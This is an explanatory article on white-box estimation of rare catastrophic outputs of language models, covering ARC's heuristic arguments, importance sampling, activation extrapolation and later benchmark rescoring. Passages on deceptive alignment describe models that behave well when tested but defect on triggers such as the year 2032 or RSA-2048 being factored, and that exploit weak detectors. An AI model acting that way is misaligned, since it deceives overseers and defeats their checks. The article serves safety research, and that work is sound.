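# White-box estimation of the probability of rare catastrophic model behavior

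## The problem, and the first proposals for reasoning from a model's internals (2022 to September 2024)

Low probability estimation is the problem of estimating how often an AI model's output has a given property when the rate is too low for ordinary testing to measure. In AI safety, the property is usually catastrophe, meaning an action so harmful that it must not happen even once. Black-box tests use only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods also use its weights (the fixed numbers that make up the network) or its activations (the numbers it computes from each input on the way to an output). The hope is to deduce from these a probability that would take too many test runs to measure. Much of the early work comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of AI alignment. In 2025, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) listed the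 problem in its request for proposals in technical AI safety.

### The formal problem

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the task for any model M that turns an input x into an output M(x). They assume an input distribution D, which is a formal rule for drawing test inputs, and a yes-or-no property C of outputs. Where the property is catastrophe, C is a catastrophe detector: it returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. The quantity to estimate is

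Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], for x drawn from D.

The detector can itself be a language model. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of "M writes buggy code", which can be defined as a formal event by having another language model read the code, reason about it and end its answer with yes or no.

Naive sampling draws inputs from D, runs the model on each and reports the fraction that the detector flags. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10 million and the budget is 65,536 runs, roughly the computing budget that Wu and Hilton allowed in their experiments. The chance of seeing no events, and so estimating a rate of zero, is (1 − 10⁻⁷)^65,536, or about 99.3%. In the other 0.7% of attempts, the tester nearly always sees a single event and reports a rate of 1 in 65,536, about 150 times too high. A tester who sees no events can rule out rates above about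 1 in 22,000 at 95% confidence, but not lower rates. Measuring the true rate to within about 10% would take around a billion runs.

### Why such small rates matter

Rare worst-case behaviors matter partly because, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, they will occur when models receive billions of queries a day. A behavior with a probability of 1 in 10 million per query would occur about a hundred times in every billion queries. A model processes far fewer inputs in training than in deployment, so training cannot be relied on to remove these behaviors. Some may never occur during training and so never be corrected.

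In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton (2025) puts more weight on distribution shift, the difference between test inputs and those in real use. An event that is extremely rare on test inputs can become common when the inputs change. On this view, a tiny estimated probability matters less as a forecast than as a sign that the model has some way of producing the catastrophe.

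In the extreme case, deceptive alignment, a model with harmful aims behaves well only when its input appears to be a test. Hilton gives the example of a model that infers the current year from every input and behaves normally until that year is 2032. A black-box tester would have to fabricate an input that the model would date to 2032. Changing the dates on newspaper articles may not be enough, since a capable model could detect other details that do not fit.

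Low probability estimation makes the tester's task easier, because the tester needs only a distribution that contains a convincing forgery, not the forgery itself. For example, a tester who doesn't know who will be president in 2032 can draw the name at random, do the same with other doubtful details, and hope that some combination would convince the model. Sampling would almost never hit that combination, but an estimator that uses the model's internals might still find, for instance, three neurons that each detect a separate clue, and determine that the bad behavior follows if all three fire together. ARC's general proposal is an input distribution "wide enough" to give some probability, however small, to any input the model could meet in deployment.

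A distribution broad enough to cover everything consists mostly of strange inputs, and on some of them a harmless model will produce something that looks bad by accident. The estimate would then be above zero for both harmless and deceptive models. Wu and Hilton accept that the scheme therefore needs a definition of catastrophe so demanding that a model would hardly ever meet it without trying to.

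### Heuristic arguments and the presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, proposed heuristic arguments, a kind of reasoning that could give a probability for an event nobody has seen. A machine can check a heuristic argument, as it can check a proof, but the conclusion is a best guess that a later argument may overturn. They compared this approach with two existing alternatives to testing. Formal proof gives certainty, but they doubted there was good reason to expect proofs of even very simple properties of very small models. Interpretability research tries to help humans understand what a network is doing, but some networks may not be understandable in that way.

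The central rule is the presumption of independence. If one knows nothing about how two quantities X and Y are related, one estimates the average of their product as the product of their averages, E[XY] = E[X]·E[Y]. Likewise, one estimates the probability that two events both happen by multiplying their probabilities.

Prime numbers show why the rule is useful and how it can fail. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes two apart. Accounting for known correlations raises that estimate by about 30%. The most important correlation is that if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and so more likely to be prime. The same reasoning about x and x + 1 also gives about N/(ln N)² pairs, but one of any two neighboring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Christiano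 and colleagues conclude that a heuristic probability covers only the uncertainty due to chance, not the possibility that someone has overlooked a connection.

Christiano and colleagues then asked for a general procedure, which they call a heuristic estimator, an efficient program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. It should behave like an average (the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates), respect proofs, ignore irrelevant or repeated arguments, and estimate the product of two quantities by multiplying their estimates when no argument links them. They knew of no estimator with all these properties. Their own attempt, cumulant propagation, can return a negative estimate for the average of a squared number. Two years later, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposed the further requirement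 that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Valid arguments do not always improve the guess, and Christiano and colleagues expect that anyone who selects arguments to mislead the estimator will usually succeed.

Reasoning from a model's internals can be much faster than sampling when events are rare. Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² by sampling would take about 2²⁵⁶ runs, while an argument from the structure of a circuit can sometimes do it almost immediately. ARC gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but treating the output as random gives the probability of that hash directly.

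A later ARC post, Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), works the idea through for a catastrophe detector. Suppose that inspection of the detector shows that it flags an output only if three conditions all hold, and that inspection of the model and the input distribution shows the conditions to be independent. Each holds once in a million runs. The probability of catastrophe is then

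10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Direct sampling would need roughly 10¹⁸ runs to find this. Estimating the three conditions separately would take at least about 3 million runs, a million for each, to get an average of one hit per condition. Even a hundred times as many would be a negligible fraction of 10¹⁸.

Multiplying the probabilities gives the right estimate only if the conditions are independent. If the first condition implies the other two, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion. Three million runs would probably expose this mistake, since about three of them would meet all the conditions at once, but they would probably miss a subtler dependence. Suppose a common cause arises once in a billion runs and triggers all three conditions, which are otherwise independent. Each condition still holds about once in a million runs, and the chance that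 3 million runs contain the common cause is about 0.3%. Yet the true probability is now 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. Only knowledge of the structure could reveal the link, so the method has to find the important correlations as well as multiply probabilities.

### Modeling a network layer by layer

Mark Xu's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, which ARC published in September 2024, applied this reasoning to neural networks. Xu imagines a powerful engineering assistant that suggests an action for each project description and must never suggest a catastrophic one, such as creating a doomsday device. The developers can use a catastrophe detector during training, but running it on every output afterwards is impractical.

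The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which a red team looks for inputs that cause a catastrophe and the developers train the model until those inputs no longer do. Users may still happen on inputs that the team never tried, or attack the model with more resources than the team had. A deceptive model may also avoid catastrophic behavior during training. Xu therefore treats the red team as a distribution over inputs. The team's process for producing inputs has some chance of producing a catastrophic one, and an estimator could quantify that chance even if the team never finds such an input.

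Xu expects even a rough estimate to distinguish a deceptive model from a benign one, because their probabilities of catastrophic behavior should be far apart. A deceptive model that recognizes tests almost perfectly will still occasionally miss one, whereas a benign model would have to arrive at a complex and harmful plan by accident.

His procedure first attaches the detector, which he assumes is also a neural network, to the end of the model. This makes one longer network with layers f₀, f₁, …, fₙ₋₁ and a final output of 0 or 1. The calculation starts with the input distribution, P₀. The next distribution, P₁, is the one from some manageable family that best fits the activations f₀ produces on inputs drawn from P₀. The same step turns P₁ into P₂, and so on up to Pₙ. The estimate is the probability that Pₙ gives to the output 1, and computing it doesn't require a catastrophic input.

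In the simplest version, every Pᵢ is a multivariate Gaussian, a many-dimensional bell curve fully described by its means and covariances. Each step computes the mean and covariance of the next layer's activations and takes the Gaussian that matches them. This is the covariance propagation algorithm from the 2022 paper. It can underestimate the probability of rare events even for a single unit. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the input to a ReLU follows a standard Gaussian, its output exceeds 4 about 3 times in 100,000. The Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the output matches the bulk of the distribution but puts that probability at about 3.5 in 10 billion, too low by a factor of roughly 90,000.

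Xu's second version replaces the single bell curve with a sum of features. Each feature is a fixed direction in the space of activations, and its strength varies randomly and independently of the others. The approach resembles a sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A standard autoencoder is trained on sampled activations, which probably include no catastrophe. Xu's variant calculates each layer's features from the distribution at the previous layer, so it can in principle represent events that appear in no sample. But its measure of fit is still an average over all inputs, so the fitting could easily leave out a "lethality" feature that might be vital for predicting a catastrophe but nearly useless for describing ordinary behavior. Xu calls finding a better measure a major open question.

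### The difficulties Xu admits, and those his readers raised

Xu calls the layer-by-layer framework fundamentally flawed because it discards information about how the network computed its activations. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x) and passes it on along with x, and the next layer computes h(x) again and checks whether the two answers agree. They always agree, but the activation model cannot capture h, so it treats the answers as independent coin flips and estimates the probability of agreement as one half.

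Modeling all the layers at once would not fix the other flaw. Consider a function on N inputs that has an even chance of being 0 everywhere and otherwise equals 1 at a single input, where no feasible computation can determine which case holds. A sensible estimate of its average is 1/(2N). A distribution limited to activations that real inputs can produce cannot give this estimate, because it must either include the activations from the one special input or give an estimate of 0. If the distribution can include impossible activations, a network that checks its own consistency will seem to fail checks that it always passes. Xu tentatively proposes tracking only summary quantities, such as means and covariances, without deriving them from a full distribution.

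Accurate estimation for arbitrary functions is also at least NP-hard, which makes a fast general algorithm unlikely. Xu's example is a model that acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a logical formula with k clauses of three variables each. A random input satisfies one clause with probability 7/8, so the presumption of independence gives (7/8)ᵏ. That is a reasonable guess if someone picked the formula at random, but a terrible one if training selected it for having many solutions. In that case, however, the training process used the relevant information, so Xu hopes to build up the estimate alongside the model, using the same information and a similar amount of compute.

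Two of the difficulties lie outside the estimator. First, a deceptive model might wait for a signal that no red team can produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve one day. Second, nobody yet knows how to build the detector. Xu's default plan is to use a weaker, trusted model that has extra time and can question the stronger one. A small chance of catching each catastrophe would be enough for his purpose. But if the detector has no chance of catching some catastrophes, and the stronger model knows which ones, a deceptive model can appear benign. ARC had given the detector lower priority because Xu thought the estimation methods were more likely to fail.

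On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Estimating tail risk in neural networks* compared its proposal with certified robustness, a field that propagates guaranteed bounds through a network and tends to get very weak ones. Xu replied that a best guess, unlike a guaranteed bound, need not get looser at every layer. He conceded that this leaves open how to tell whether the guesses are reasonable, especially once developers train a model against them.

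A harder objection was that an estimator might miss a common cause. For example, a model might plan to misbehave once someone factors RSA-2048, a very large number used as a cryptographic challenge, and run N separate checks to confirm that this has happened. An estimator that misses the common cause behind the checks will underestimate the risk by a factor exponential in N. The commenter expected this pattern to be fairly common, since networks often combine many pieces of evidence to infer a single cause. An estimator can also overestimate the risk. A model might invent fake bioweapon instructions for a novel but never give real ones, and an estimator that cannot tell the two apart will overestimate the risk of real instructions. Xu agreed, and thought it "overall not that likely that everything pans out as hoped". In ARC's experiments by then, approaches like his had not beaten baselines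 built on importance sampling, a method that draws more of the inputs likely to cause the rare event and then corrects the estimate for having done so.

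## The first measurements on small language models (October 2024)

In ARC's first empirical paper, Wu and Hilton tested estimation methods on language models small enough to run billions of times. This let them count how often a rare output occurred and compare that count with each method's estimate, which used far fewer runs. They tested importance sampling and activation extrapolation, which grew out of ARC's ideas. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's activations or output scores and estimates the rare output's probability from the distribution's tail. Importance sampling gave better estimates.

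### The test

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, which is higher for tokens that are more likely to come next. Wu and Hilton always took the token with the highest logit as the output. The "catastrophe" was the model outputting a chosen target token, such as "tree". They used three transformers (the standard design for language models) with one, two and four layers. Each had a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and was trained on web text and Python code.

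The inputs came from eight distributions and were 21 to 34 tokens long. Some imitated Python code, English or Spanish, while others consisted of hexadecimal characters or of capital letters after the words "He screamed". In all eight, each token was drawn independently, so the "English" inputs were strings of unrelated words. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four of the distributions and ran the finished versions on the other four, with similar results.

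To estimate the true rates, the researchers ran each model on 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens per distribution at random from those with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The lowest of these rates are noisy, since an output with a rate of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

Each method could use about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model runs per target, too few for naive sampling to find most of the targets even once.

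### Two ways to search for the rare output

Importance sampling rests on a short identity. Let p(x) be the probability of input x under the original distribution, and let 1[M(x) = t] equal 1 if the model outputs the target t and 0 if it doesn't. The rate to estimate is the sum over all inputs

Σ p(x) · 1[M(x) = t].

Let q(x) be the probability of x under some other distribution. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

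Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · 1[M(x) = t].

The second sum is an average over inputs drawn from q, so a tester can estimate it by sampling from q, weighting each input that produces the target by p(x)/q(x), counting the others as zero, and averaging. The estimate is correct on average as long as q gives some probability to every input that produces the target.

For example, suppose that the true rate is 10⁻⁷ and that q makes every triggering input a million times more likely. A tenth of the draws then produce the target, each with a weight of one in a million. Of 65,536 draws, about 6,550 would produce the target, and the estimate would be within a percent or two of the true rate. In practice, nobody knows the triggering inputs in advance. If q gives too little probability to a large group of them, the estimate will usually be too low, and if no draw produces the target, the estimate is zero.

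Wu and Hilton built q in two ways. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) still chooses each token independently, but changes the odds. It runs the model on a batch of inputs and computes the gradient of the target's logit, which shows roughly how much the logit would change if a given token stood at a given position. The average over many inputs is that token's score, sᵢ(x) for token x at position i. The new probability of the token is proportional to

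pᵢ(x) · exp(sᵢ(x)/T),

where pᵢ(x) is its original probability. The temperature T controls how far q moves from the original distribution. At T = 1, a token that scores 3 points more than another becomes about 20 times likelier relative to it.

The scores are computed from inputs drawn from q, which itself depends on the scores, so ITGIS starts with all scores at zero and updates the scores and q in turn over 256 batches of 256 inputs. The final estimate is the average of the estimates from each batch. Because ITGIS adds up the separate effects of tokens, it can miss outputs that depend on combinations of tokens, such as one that appears only when the last two tokens are the same.

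Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the input as a whole, using

q(x) = p(x) · exp(Mₜ(x)/T) / Z,

where Mₜ(x) is the target's logit on input x and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. There is no direct way to draw inputs from this distribution, so MHIS takes a random walk that, in the long run, visits each input in proportion to q(x). At each step it picks a random position in the current input and uses the gradient to propose a new token there, favoring tokens that should raise the target's logit. It then accepts or rejects the change at random. The chance of acceptance depends on how much likelier the new input is under q, with a correction for the bias in the proposals. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that searches for prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

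The experiment used 32 parallel walks, discarding the first 1,024 steps of each and keeping the next 2,048, for a total of 65,536 inputs. Each input that produces the target has the weight p(x)/q(x) = Z · exp(−Mₜ(x)/T). The same inputs give an estimate of Z, because the average of exp(−Mₜ(x)/T) under q is 1/Z.

### Two ways to extrapolate from activations

Activation extrapolation can estimate the target's probability even when no sampled input produces it. The simpler version, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), served as a baseline. It computes the target's logit minus the highest logit on each of 65,536 ordinary inputs. The difference is zero when the target has the highest logit and negative otherwise. GLD fits a Gaussian to these differences and estimates the probability as the area under the curve at or above zero. For example, if the differences average −12 with a standard deviation of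 2, zero is six standard deviations above the mean, and the estimate is about 1 in a billion. In practice, Wu and Hilton used a similar formula with four adjustable constants, which they fitted to the known rates.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) came out of a failed attempt to model the logits as Gaussian. Hilton later explained that the Gaussian did not capture the tails. The useful part was splitting the data into two pieces.

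QLD starts from the activations just before the output, a vector v of 512 numbers that the model multiplies by a fixed matrix to get all the logits. The method collects v on n ordinary inputs, then computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ. It next finds a matrix A with AAᵀ = Σ and transforms each sample to

u = A⁻¹(v − μ).

This step, known as whitening, gives every coordinate a mean of zero and a variance of one, and removes the correlations between coordinates. QLD then chooses a direction d and splits each u into a part a along d and a remainder b. It combines every a with every b, which turns the n real samples into n² synthetic ones. The estimate is the fraction of synthetic samples on which the target has the highest logit.

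With n = 65,536, there are about 4.3 billion combinations, but QLD doesn't have to check them one by one. The target's logit must exceed each of the others, and each of these conditions is a linear inequality, so for a fixed b, the values of a that satisfy all of them form a single interval. QLD sorts the a values once and can then quickly count how many fall inside each interval.

The recombination applies the presumption of independence, and it gives the right answer on average only if a and b are independent. Whitening removes correlation, but a and b can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. For instance, both might tend to be large in magnitude on the same unusual inputs, with signs that vary so that the correlation cancels out.

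QLD also works best when a and b contribute about equally to the output. By Wu and Hilton's formulas for two independent Gaussian parts, estimating the probability of an event with a rate of 10⁻⁹ takes about 32,000 samples if the parts matter equally and 100,000 if one matters twice as much as the other. If only one part matters, it takes a billion, the same as naive sampling. To balance the parts, they chose d as the direction of the shortest whitened vector that makes the model output the target.

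They also tried QLD with many more samples. Its estimates improved but leveled off while still worse than those from importance sampling. Enough samples should remove the error from an unequal split, so they concluded that the remaining error came from the independence assumption.

QLD, the white-box method tested in the experiment, analyzes only the last step of the computation and is much simpler than the layer-by-layer modeling ARC had proposed a month earlier. Wu's undergraduate thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), reports that the researchers also tried methods based on covariance propagation, which did poorly because the models' activations were far from Gaussian. Hilton concedes that the line between white-box and black-box is somewhat arbitrary here. He counts importance sampling as black-box, though both versions use gradients, which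 depend on the model's weights.

### How the estimates were scored

To score an estimate, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss. If k is the true rate divided by the estimate, the loss is

k − ln k − 1.

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate. Because it depends only on the ratio of the true rate to the estimate, an error by a factor of ten counts the same for a rate of 10⁻⁹ as for one of 10⁻⁵. Underestimates have a larger loss than overestimates by the same factor. If the true rate is 10⁻⁷, an estimate of 10⁻⁸ has a loss of 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7, while an estimate of 10⁻⁶ has a loss of 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4. For errors by a factor of 100, the losses are about 94 and 3.6. The loss is also a proper scoring rule, which means that someone unsure of the true rate does best, on average, by reporting their expected value for it.

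An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and the methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b, choosing a, b and c to minimize the loss. The constant b turns zeros into small positive numbers. They fit a, b and c separately for each method and input distribution, and scored each token using values fit on the other tokens.

The fit makes the methods look better than they would in real use. If a method's estimates were all ten times too high, for example, the fit would divide them by ten. The scores therefore show how well each method distinguishes rarer outputs from less rare ones, more than how accurate its raw estimates are. The fit also requires known true rates, and Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that these would generally not be available in deployment.

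### Results

The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. The first row is the lowest loss possible when every token gets the same estimate, which Wu and Hilton treat as the performance of naive sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
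| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance sampling methods beat QLD on average at every size, and QLD beat GLD, which was barely better than a constant estimate. ITGIS did best on the one-layer model, ITGIS and MHIS performed almost equally at two layers, and MHIS was clearly better at four. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens, which ITGIS ignores. QLD's advantage over the constant estimate shrank with size, from 0.80 to 0.46.

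Even the best estimates were rough. Wu and Hilton also scored the methods by the squared error in the logarithm of the probability, with a separate fit. By this measure, on the four-layer model, MHIS was typically off by a factor of about 5, QLD by about 9 and the constant by about 14.

The losses behind these averages differed widely between distributions. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 and QLD a loss of 2.39 on prompts that follow a simple repeating pattern. On the Spanish inputs, QLD beat MHIS at all three model sizes. But QLD had the lowest loss in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, the one-layer model on Spanish.

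The comparison gave the importance sampling methods more compute. MHIS used 1.5 times as many runs as the others, counting the steps it discarded, and both importance sampling methods had to compute gradients as well as run the model. More importantly, they needed new samples for every target token, while QLD reused the same 65,536 samples for all 256 tokens. For one model and one distribution, ITGIS therefore used about 17 million runs, 256 times as many as QLD. The comparison is fair for a tester who cares about a single event, but it understates QLD's efficiency for one who wants to check many.

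In a LessWrong discussion, *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, a researcher working on ARC's approach called the paper "a negative result about our agenda" because the method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline. The researcher added that these were only first experiments and were not conclusive.

### Why ARC still preferred activation extrapolation

Wu and Hilton remained more interested in activation extrapolation, for two reasons. First, a search for triggering inputs can be hopeless. In the SHA-256 example, importance sampling would return zero, while treating the output as random gives the correct answer of about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

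This example supports the general idea more than it supports QLD. With 65,536 samples, QLD's smallest possible nonzero estimate is 1 in 4.3 billion, so it would almost certainly return zero for the hash too. Wu notes that splitting the activations into k parts instead of two would give nᵏ synthetic samples, though counting the successes would take longer. He and Hilton also tried modeling one of the two parts as a Gaussian, which can give a positive estimate even when every synthetic sample is far from producing the target, but this did worse than standard QLD in their tests.

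The second reason is that developers who can calculate how an estimate changes with the model's weights can adjust those weights to lower it. Only inputs that produce the bad output contribute to an importance sampling estimate, so lowering it is essentially adversarial training. Conversely, any red-teaming method can be used for importance sampling if the tester can compute the importance weights p(x)/q(x). Importance sampling therefore offers little protection against triggers that a red team could not find. An activation extrapolation estimate comes from the model's activations on ordinary inputs, so training could in principle lower it even if nobody found a trigger.

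Wu's thesis tested whether an estimate based on a network's structure can work as a training target, but for ordinary accuracy rather than rare events. A tiny change in a classifier's weights usually leaves its accuracy on a finite sample unchanged, so the gradient is zero and can't guide training. Developers usually train on cross-entropy loss instead, which is lower when the model gives the right answer a higher probability. Wu designed an alternative, Gaussian Mixture Half-space Pruning (GMHP), whose estimate of accuracy over the whole input distribution changes smoothly with the weights. GMHP represents the inputs as a mixture of Gaussians. At each neuron, it splits every Gaussian into one for inputs that activate the neuron and one for inputs that don't, then keeps the 10,000 most probable of the resulting Gaussians.

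Wu trained 16 recurrent networks, each with fewer than 100 parameters, to find the second-largest number in a short list, first on cross-entropy and then with GMHP. Training with GMHP raised accuracy in 11 of the networks, by up to 3.3 percentage points, and lowered it in the other five, by up to 3.1. A smoothed version of accuracy, calculated from samples, did better than GMHP in 13 of the 16. In a smaller case, with lists of three numbers, Wu could calculate accuracy exactly, and training on the exact value raised it from 83.8% to 85.4%.

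GMHP underestimated one network's accuracy by many percentage points, but its estimate rose and fell closely with the true accuracy during training. An inaccurate estimate can therefore still be useful for training. However, the method relied on special features of the task, and nobody had yet shown the same result for rare outputs of a language model.

### Limits of the experiment

A single forbidden token is a poor stand-in for a catastrophe, since developers could block it with a filter. The behaviors that worry ARC involve long stretches of text or many actions in the world, such as forming a plan and carrying it out. Independent input tokens are also unrealistic. ITGIS depends on them, while QLD and GLD would work unchanged on any inputs. Wu and Hilton suggest using a second model to generate more natural inputs, whose distribution would still be formally defined.

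The Alignment Research Center says that more advanced forms of importance sampling, such as Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo, a method for sampling text with a desired property, might have beaten both ITGIS and MHIS. Wu and Hilton did not implement them because they were more interested in activation extrapolation, so the experiment may understate how far ahead the search-based methods were.

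## What Open Philanthropy asked for in 2025, and the estimators that followed

In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy said it expected to spend roughly $40 million on technical research in 21 areas, with most grants between $50,000 and $5 million. One area was "white-box estimation of rare misbehavior", in a group called "Trust from first principles". The group's rationale was that people trust nuclear power plants and orbital rockets because of validated theories, not just trial and error. Open Philanthropy hoped for a similar basis for trusting AI that wouldn't require understanding every detail of a particular model.

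The accompanying guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), repeats ARC's argument that a model's internals might reveal a risk that a search over inputs would miss. Open Philanthropy preferred settings where researchers can find the true rate by brute-force sampling and use it to check methods that need less compute. It wanted better activation extrapolation, particularly using findings from interpretability, and "to a lesser degree" better importance sampling, for which it suggested multilevel splitting and twisted sequential Monte Carlo as starting points. Like ARC, it preferred activation extrapolation even though importance sampling had done better in the 2024 experiments. The guide called the area a favorite for researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds.

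The same funder supported at least two later papers, though neither names this request as the source of the money. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge partial support from Coefficient Giving, and Angell and colleagues list Open Philanthropy among their funders. Angell and colleagues also received a grant from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, whose agenda, according to UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods*, includes low probability estimation.

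### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. It needs a score s that measures how close a sample is to the event, not just whether the event occurred. If the event is a score of at least τ, the tester sets rising thresholds L₁, L₂, …, L_K, with L_K = τ. The probability is then

Pr[s ≥ τ] = Pr[s ≥ L₁] · Pr[s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁] · … · Pr[s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1}].

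If each of six steps has a probability of 1/10, the event has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and a tester would need a million ordinary samples to expect to see it once. With 1,000 independent samples per step, or 6,000 in all, the tester could estimate each factor to within about 10% and the product to within about 25%. Each factor is conditional on the step before, so this calculation doesn't assume independence, unlike ARC's example of three independent conditions.

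The hard part is getting samples above each threshold. The algorithm starts with ordinary samples, discards those below L₁ and copies the rest until the population returns to its original size. It then spreads the copies out by moving each one in a random walk that never falls below L₁, and repeats the process with L₂. If the walk is too slow, the population consists of near-duplicates and the estimate is unreliable. The adaptive version chooses each threshold from the current scores so that a fixed share of the population passes.

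Such a walk doesn't suit text because a token can't change by a small amount, so Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to activations. Their method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), uses the activations just before the model's final normalization and the matrix that produces the logits. The score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the model outputs the target when the score is above zero.

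GA-AMLS collects activations on 65,536 ordinary inputs and whitens them, as QLD does. It then assumes that each whitened coordinate independently follows a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. Parulekar and Liu call this assumed distribution of activations the prior. The algorithm moves 2,000 activation vectors through the rising thresholds, taking 900 random-walk steps at each threshold. The gradient of the prior steers the walk toward plausible activations, while the thresholds force it toward the target.

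About 40% of the vectors pass each threshold, so reaching a rate of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 thresholds and 40 million score evaluations. Each evaluation runs only the end of the model, but for each target GA-AMLS still takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD and 3 to 7 times as long as the importance sampling methods.

### Scoring the 2024 benchmark again

Parulekar and Liu tested GA-AMLS on the three models and eight input distributions that Wu and Hilton had used, but changed the scoring. They score the raw estimates, without the fit to known true rates that Wu and Hilton had used to handle zeros. For a true rate q and an estimate p, their Shifted-Power Bregman loss is

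q^(α−2) · ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from q to p.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p is zero. The exponent α controls how much larger the loss is for an underestimate than for an overestimate by the same factor. At α = 1.5 the two have about the same loss. At α = 2, with ε set to zero, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public code for QLD, which improved QLD's results.

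The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions.

| Method | 1 layer, α = 1.5 | 2 layers, α = 1.5 | 4 layers, α = 1.5 | 1 layer, α = 2 | 2 layers, α = 2 | 4 layers, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

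Both activation methods now beat both importance sampling methods, the opposite of the 2024 result for QLD. The main reason is that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets, and the 2024 fit had turned those zeros into small positive numbers. The penalty for a zero depends on ε. With the value used at α = 1.5, an estimate of zero for a true rate of 10⁻⁷ has a loss of about 330. When Parulekar and Liu increased ε, the losses of the importance sampling methods fell steeply. Raw importance sampling estimates are therefore often unusable at this budget, but the size of the gap between them and the activation methods depends partly on the choice of ε.

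The activation methods also made large errors. At α = 1.5, an estimate 110 times too high has a loss of about 17, and an estimate 1,300 times too high has a loss of about 67. The worst targets dominate the average losses, so the typical error was smaller.

GA-AMLS did better than QLD at α = 1.5, though only barely on the two-layer model, but QLD did better on all three models at α = 2. QLD usually overestimates, especially for the rarest targets. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average, but some of its estimates are far too low. At α = 2, ignoring ε, an estimate 10,000 times too high has a loss of about 8, while one 10,000 times too low has a loss of nearly 10,000. One such underestimate among 256 targets adds 39 to the average loss, which is about five times QLD's average loss on the one-layer model.

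Parulekar and Liu suggest that auditors of catastrophic risk may prefer a method that errs on the high side. However, QLD's overestimates are a side effect of treating dependent quantities as independent, and QLD can't be relied on to overestimate. On hexadecimal inputs to the two-layer model, its average loss was about 14,600 at α = 2, and only severe underestimates can produce a loss that large.

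The advantage of GA-AMLS at α = 1.5 comes from the rarer outputs. For outputs with rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁷, QLD had the lower loss on the two- and four-layer models. The measured rates of the rarest outputs are noisy, but GA-AMLS also did better on all three models for outputs that occurred 50 to 200 times in the 4.3 billion runs, where the error in the measured rate is at most about 14%.

### When the prior is wrong

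GA-AMLS estimates how often the target would appear if activations followed the prior. This may differ from how often the target appears on real inputs. If the tails of the prior are too thin, the extreme activations that produce a rare output will seem much less likely than they are. For example, a coordinate exceeds 8 about once in 4,000 draws from the Student-t distribution that Parulekar and Liu use, but less than once in 10¹⁵ draws from a standard Gaussian.

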